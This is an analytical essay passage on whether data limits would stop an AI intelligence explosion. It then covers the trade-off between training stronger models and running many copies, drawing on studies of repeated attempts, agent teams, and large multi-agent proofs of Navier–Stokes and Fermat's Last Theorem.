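Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) divides the data problem into three parts. Quantity means more of the kind of data a developer already has, such as more coding problems of the same difficulty. Quality means better examples of the same skills, such as an expert's worked solution in place of a student's. Coverage means examples of skills missing from the data. For example, a developer might have thousands of finished spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built one.

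Reinforcement learning helps most with quantity and, when answers can be checked, with quality. A model can find a better solution than any person has written, as long as the grader scores it correctly. Coverage is harder to improve, because practice in one field doesn't reliably carry over to another. When Cheng's group trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one model's score rose while the other's fell.

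Forethought accepts that this could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because developers might have to build training tasks for many parts of a researcher's job. Its main claim is that if a software intelligence explosion followed, with the supply of chips roughly fixed, the need for data would slow progress but not prevent it from accelerating.

On quantity, Forethought argues that better software achieves the same ability with less compute and data, and that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Quality becomes a problem once AI surpasses the best human experts, because people can no longer supply better examples and AI has to produce them itself. Coverage suffers because new methods have no textbooks, forum answers or code libraries. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of human-written documents, but an AI that invents a replacement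 starts with almost none. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax".

The argument for continued acceleration depends on these handicaps slowing every step about equally. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If poor data makes each take 50 percent longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and progress still speeds up. But if the slowdown factor grew by a third with each step, from 1.5 to 2 to about 2.67, all three would take 18 months and the acceleration would disappear.

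The handicap might grow if checking answers becomes harder as AI research advances. Forethought says that people and AI systems can usually set and check a challenge more easily than they can solve it. This is true of proofs and much of coding, but less true of research judgement, where finding out whether an idea was good may take a large training run. Forethought offers one piece of evidence that the handicap is small. In many areas, training data has already come close to the best human quality, and progress there may not have slowed.

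Forethought also concedes that the explosion could fail to accelerate if many improvements work only at growing scale, as the comparison of LSTMs and transformers suggests. It counts this as a limit on compute, not data. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the essay's claim narrower than its title suggests, since something else may prevent an explosion even if data doesn't.

### Learning from as few examples as people need

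The forecast for the wider economy depends on a learning method that doesn't exist yet. Forethought expects that by the end of the explosion, AI will be able to learn real jobs from as few examples as a person needs, or fewer. It suggests this could come from better training from scratch, better learning from material in the model's context, synthetic data, or an entirely new approach. Human brains prove that such learning is possible, but AI researchers might not find a way to do it during the explosion. Forethought says it is unclear how much more data-efficient language model training has become so far.

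Some known ways to save data would also be hard to use. Strong weight decay roughly halved the text that Kim's largest model needed, but it took about 1,100 times the compute of a Chinchilla-sized model. During an explosion with a fixed supply of chips, developers couldn't save much data this way and would need methods that don't use more compute.

Timing is another difficulty, because Forethought expects early AI systems that do research to be weak at learning from few examples, just when they would have to invent and master methods that nobody has written about. They might still succeed by working fast and running many copies in parallel. But they couldn't rely on the efficient learning that the essay expects of later systems, because they would have to build those systems first.

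Forethought argues that a method developed inside a data centre would work outside it, citing AlphaZero, a program that used one learning method to master both chess and Go, and the transformer, which spread from text to images, sound and robot control. Both are good examples of a learning method working in new fields, but both still needed large amounts of experience or data in each field, so neither shows that a method that learns from little data in one field will do so in the next. Human learning is the only example of that ability carrying over, though developers, unlike evolution, could test for it deliberately.

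If the method did exist, collecting the data might be quick. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would provide about 300 years of experience in one job. Companies might refuse to share such records, but Forethought expects competition and exclusive deals to overcome most of the resistance. It guesses that AI would automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. That seems plausible for jobs where mistakes show up within days. Where results take years, as with a new drug or a bridge, four months of recordings would show what people did but not whether it worked.

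## Stronger models or more copies: vertical and horizontal scaling

A developer with more compute can scale vertically, by training a stronger model, or horizontally, by running more copies of the model it already has. The copies can make separate attempts at a problem or work as a team of agents, which carry out a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser. The terms come from computer engineering, where a company whose website gets too many visitors can buy a bigger server (vertical) or add servers (horizontal). AI researchers use them loosely. For example, letting a single model think longer makes one agent stronger, but it uses extra compute each time someone runs the model, as running copies does. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) makes a similar distinction between structure scaling, which adds agents or roles,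 and capability scaling, which gives agents new abilities.

Horizontal scaling is appealing when training data is short because it needs no new text. But it uses extra compute every time the model answers a question, whereas a training run uses compute only once. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, so the compute that trains a model on 36 trillion tokens could generate about 108 trillion tokens with the same model. At 100 attempts per question and 10,000 tokens per attempt, that would cover 108 million questions. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could receive that many in a day.

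### One success in many attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems solved at least once. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, the coverage of the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with one attempt. On a set of mathematics problems, the coverage of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters rose from 0.27 to 57 percent. But none of the eight Pythia models solved a single problem from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, in 10,000 attempts.

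For most models and tasks, coverage roughly followed

log(coverage) ≈ a · k^b

where k is the number of attempts and a and b are negative constants. OpenAI had used the same form to forecast GPT-4's pass rates, with training compute in place of k.

On a single problem, the effect of more attempts is easy to calculate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

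1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds in 1 percent of its attempts at a problem has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and an over 99 percent chance in 500. If the model has this 1 percent chance on half the problems in a test and no chance on the other half, coverage can't exceed 50 percent, however many attempts it makes. The table compares this test with one where the model has a 0.5 percent chance on every problem.

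| Attempts | Half the problems impossible | All problems possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 30 | 13.0% | 14.0% |
| 100 | 31.7% | 39.4% |
| 500 | 49.7% | 91.8% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 99.3% |

With ten attempts or fewer, a developer couldn't tell from the average score which test it was looking at.

### Where the power law comes from

For a single problem, −log(success) is close to (1 − p)^k when k is large, so it shrinks by a constant factor with each further attempt. This exponential fall is much faster than the power law in Brown's curves. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that individual mathematics problems follow the exponential, and showed that the power law appears only when one averages over problems of different difficulty.

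After k attempts, a model has probably solved most problems on which its success rate is well above 1/k. The remaining failures are mostly problems with lower rates, so the average depends on how many very hard problems there are. Suppose that near p = 0 the density of problems with success rate p is C · p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. The share still unsolved is then

∫ (1 − p)^k · C · p^(b−1) dp ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

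Γ(b) depends only on b, so the share of failures falls as a power of k. If success rates are spread evenly near zero, b is 1 and doubling the attempts halves the failures. If very hard problems are more common and b is 0.3, halving the failures takes ten times as many attempts.

Developers can therefore forecast coverage better by estimating how success rates are distributed across problems and calculating the curve from that. On artificial data, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this cut the error in the exponent to about a tenth of what they got by fitting the curve directly. However, the method can't identify impossible problems. With 1,000 attempts each, a problem with a success rate of one in a million will almost certainly look the same as one with a rate of zero, so the method has to assume a smooth distribution at rates too low to measure. The power law also has no floor, like Kaplan's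 loss curve, which implies that coverage eventually reaches 100 percent. If half the problems are impossible, −log(coverage) can never fall below 0.69.

### Finding the right answer

Coverage is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Software can check a formal proof, and tests can check most code, though Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results. Without a checker, most of the benefit disappears. When Brown and colleagues increased an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's attempts per mathematics problem from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. But when a majority vote or a model trained to score answers chose the final answer, the share of correct answers rose from 40.5 to 41.4 percent at best.

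Voting picks the most common answer, so it fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 13 open models in groups of up to 30 copies. The chance that at least one copy was right grew by 5 to 20 percentage points, but voting captured almost none of that gain. Averaging also did little to improve rough numerical estimates, because errors shared by all the copies made up about 87 percent of the squared error.

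### A small model many times or a large one once

Brown's group also compared Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters at equal compute, which gave the small model roughly nine attempts for each attempt by the large one. The small model had higher coverage on all three sets of mathematics problems, but the large one was almost always the better use of compute on CodeContests. Price can also favour the weaker model. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts with DeepSeek's model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6 percent of the problems, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7 percent.

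The gains from a new generation of models can be much larger than these savings. *EvoMAS* (2026), a paper about software that designs teams of agents, reports results on SWE-bench Verified, a related set of software faults. Choosing the best of ten attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 40 million tokens and solved 37.8 percent of the faults, while a single attempt by Claude 4.5 Sonnet used 2.7 million tokens and solved 70.4 percent. An AI judge picked the best attempt, so it may have passed over some correct ones. None of these comparisons includes the cost of training the stronger model, which matters less the more people use it.

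### Tasks that gain from a team

Agents in a team can divide the work and exchange results, which separate attempts can't do. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind, a lead agent assigned and checked the work. In the second, the agents debated as equals, and the third combined the two approaches. In the fourth, the agents worked alone and a program joined their outputs without checking them. A 2026 revision of the paper covers six tests. Changes in the table are relative to the single agent's score.

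| Test | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on the web) | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

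Across all the tests and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3 percent. Financial analysis gained most because it divides easily. One agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news and a third looks at operations. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the item. A team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

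Kim and colleagues estimate that using a team of agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. This threshold is rough, since their formula explained only 37 percent of the variation in results it had not been fitted to. Teams did slightly better than a single agent on Workbench, even though the single agent scored 63 percent, and hardly better on Terminal-Bench, where it scored only 34 percent. The teams also had at most four agents, so the threshold may not apply to much larger teams.

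### Teams and single agents with equal budgets

Teams of agents usually use more tokens than single agents, so some of their apparent advantage comes from extra compute. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave both the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require linking several facts. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

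They also offer a theoretical reason. Let C be everything the single agent can see, M the messages that a team passes on after reading C, and Y the right answer. Because the messages are derived from C, they can't hold more information about the answer:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here, I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it sees. Tran and Kiela note that models often use long contexts badly, so a team may do better. The argument also leaves out the time needed to work out what the information implies. The axioms of mathematics contain all the information needed to prove a theorem, but working out the proof may take years. A team can speed up that work even if it never has more information than one agent.

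*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company General Reasoning, supports this view of what teams are good for. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 120-billion-parameter model to work in organisations of up to nine agents. A leader with eight specialists scored 39.0 percent on a test of olympiad-level proofs, compared with 23.8 percent for one agent. But across 12 tests, a single agent given as many output tokens as the team recovered about four fifths of the team's gain. The team's main advantage was speed, since by the researchers' calculation it reached similar scores in about a third of the time. Teamwork also seems to require training. When two other models used the same set-up without this training, their scores fell on 12 of 16 tests.

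*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that communication between agents helps. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team that shared notes did as well as four times as many independent agents, and its advantage grew with team size. Four communicating agents also compressed a program for recognising handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human solution.

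Shared notes help most when a problem needs several discoveries. Suppose it needs two, and an agent has a 1 percent chance of making each. An agent working alone has a 0.01 percent chance of making both, so at least one of 100 independent agents succeeds about 1 percent of the time. If the agents share the first discovery and then all work on the second, they complete each stage 63 percent of the time and solve the whole problem 40 percent of the time. This requires them to recognise the first discovery when one of them makes it. Park and colleagues found that independent agents may do better when progress is hard to measure or compute is limited.

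Extra agents also have to read one another's messages and avoid repeating work. In *AgentFugue* (2026), a study of agents searching for information, the quality of each agent's work stopped improving at about five copies. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of software development, each agent used the fewest tokens when there were about eight agents, and more tokens beyond that. Better organisation can reduce this overhead. The coding company Cursor had two generations of its agent swarm build the database program SQLite from scratch. Lin (2026) reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

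### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

In September 2026, OpenAI used a far larger team of agents to solve the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. The proof shows that, under the standard equations of fluid flow, a smoothly moving fluid driven by a smooth outside force can speed up without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens.

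If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, a single agent writing at their average speed would have needed about 100 years to produce as much text, so working in parallel was the only practical way to generate that many tokens. Generating them took roughly a thousandth of the compute needed to train the same model on 36 trillion tokens, excluding the compute the agents used for reading. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

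The agents shared discoveries much as in the two-step example. Nearly 100 of them first took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler solution, and passed useful ideas between groups trying different approaches.

But an unknown share of the result came from vertical scaling. The agents ran on an unreleased model that was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI switched them to a further-trained version during the effort. The company also couldn't rule out that its models had improved partly through data from two mathematicians who used its products while working on similar problems. It reported no run with 10,000 copies of GPT-6 Astra, or with 100 copies of the new model on Navier–Stokes, so we can't tell from this case whether the model or the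 number of copies mattered more.

### Two teams on Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem come closer to a comparison because both had the same goal. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem, and the agents had to write a proof that the proof-checking program Lean could verify. In the first run, in August 2026, dozens of agents took 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens. Anthropic says early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform called Prove2Me, which kept a shared map of what they had proved and what they could try next. They also checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that this caught several false statements early.

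The second run used 1,000 agents and a newer model, an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. It took 28.7 hours and 2 billion tokens, a third as many as the first run (Martin, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). At $40 per million output tokens, the price given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), those tokens would cost about $80,000.

The second team was about nine times faster because it needed roughly a third as many tokens and wrote roughly three times as many per hour. Only the increase in tokens per hour is a direct effect of more agents, and it is small for such a large increase in their number. Many of the 1,000 agents may have spent much of their time waiting for others or for Lean. The saving in tokens could come from the better model, but the second team also started with 47 proved lemmas from the first proof and a list of 60 statements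 to prove.

More than half of the 100-agent runs on a single shared machine also had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Martin and colleagues gave each of the 1,000 agents its own virtual machine, set up a shared database for claiming tasks, and made one agent the leader of the other 999. Using a leader fits with Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools but have trouble when they must cooperate as equals.

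Mathematics suits large teams unusually well because a long proof divides into thousands of smaller statements, and Lean can check each one. Few other kinds of work have both properties, so 10,000 agents may help less elsewhere. More generally, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that swarms of agents will bring dramatic increases in what AI can do.

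### When a stronger model makes copies more valuable

Whether stronger models gain more from copies depends on how hard the task is for them. With independent attempts and a reliable checker, attempt number k adds

p · (1 − p)^(k−1)

to the chance of success. This is largest when p = 1/k. Below that point, a stronger model makes another copy more valuable. Above it, the earlier attempts have probably succeeded already, so a stronger model makes another copy less valuable. The table shows the effect of going from 100 to 200 attempts.

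| Success rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 200 attempts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 points |
| 0.5% | 39.4% | 63.3% | 23.9 points |
| 5% | 99.4% | 99.997% | 0.6 points |

This may explain why researchers have reached different conclusions. Kim and colleagues saw little or no gain mostly on tests that a single agent already passed about half the time, so a stronger model left less for a team to add. On a problem like Navier–Stokes, a single agent's chance is presumably tiny, and a better model could raise it enough to make running 10,000 copies worth the money. Conclusions can also depend on how researchers measure the gain. With equal token budgets, the teams that *EvoMAS* designed beat a single agent by 9.1 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.7 points with the much stronger Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The stronger model gained fewer points, but using a team eliminated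 about a quarter of its single-agent failures, compared with 14 percent for the weaker model.

Stronger models and more copies often complement each other. More copies can't help with a problem the model has no chance of solving, which requires a better model. If the better model has only a small chance, it may still need thousands of attempts. Copies can also help train the next model, since their attempts at checkable problems can be used for reinforcement learning. The developer then pays for those attempts once, during training, instead of every time someone asks a question.
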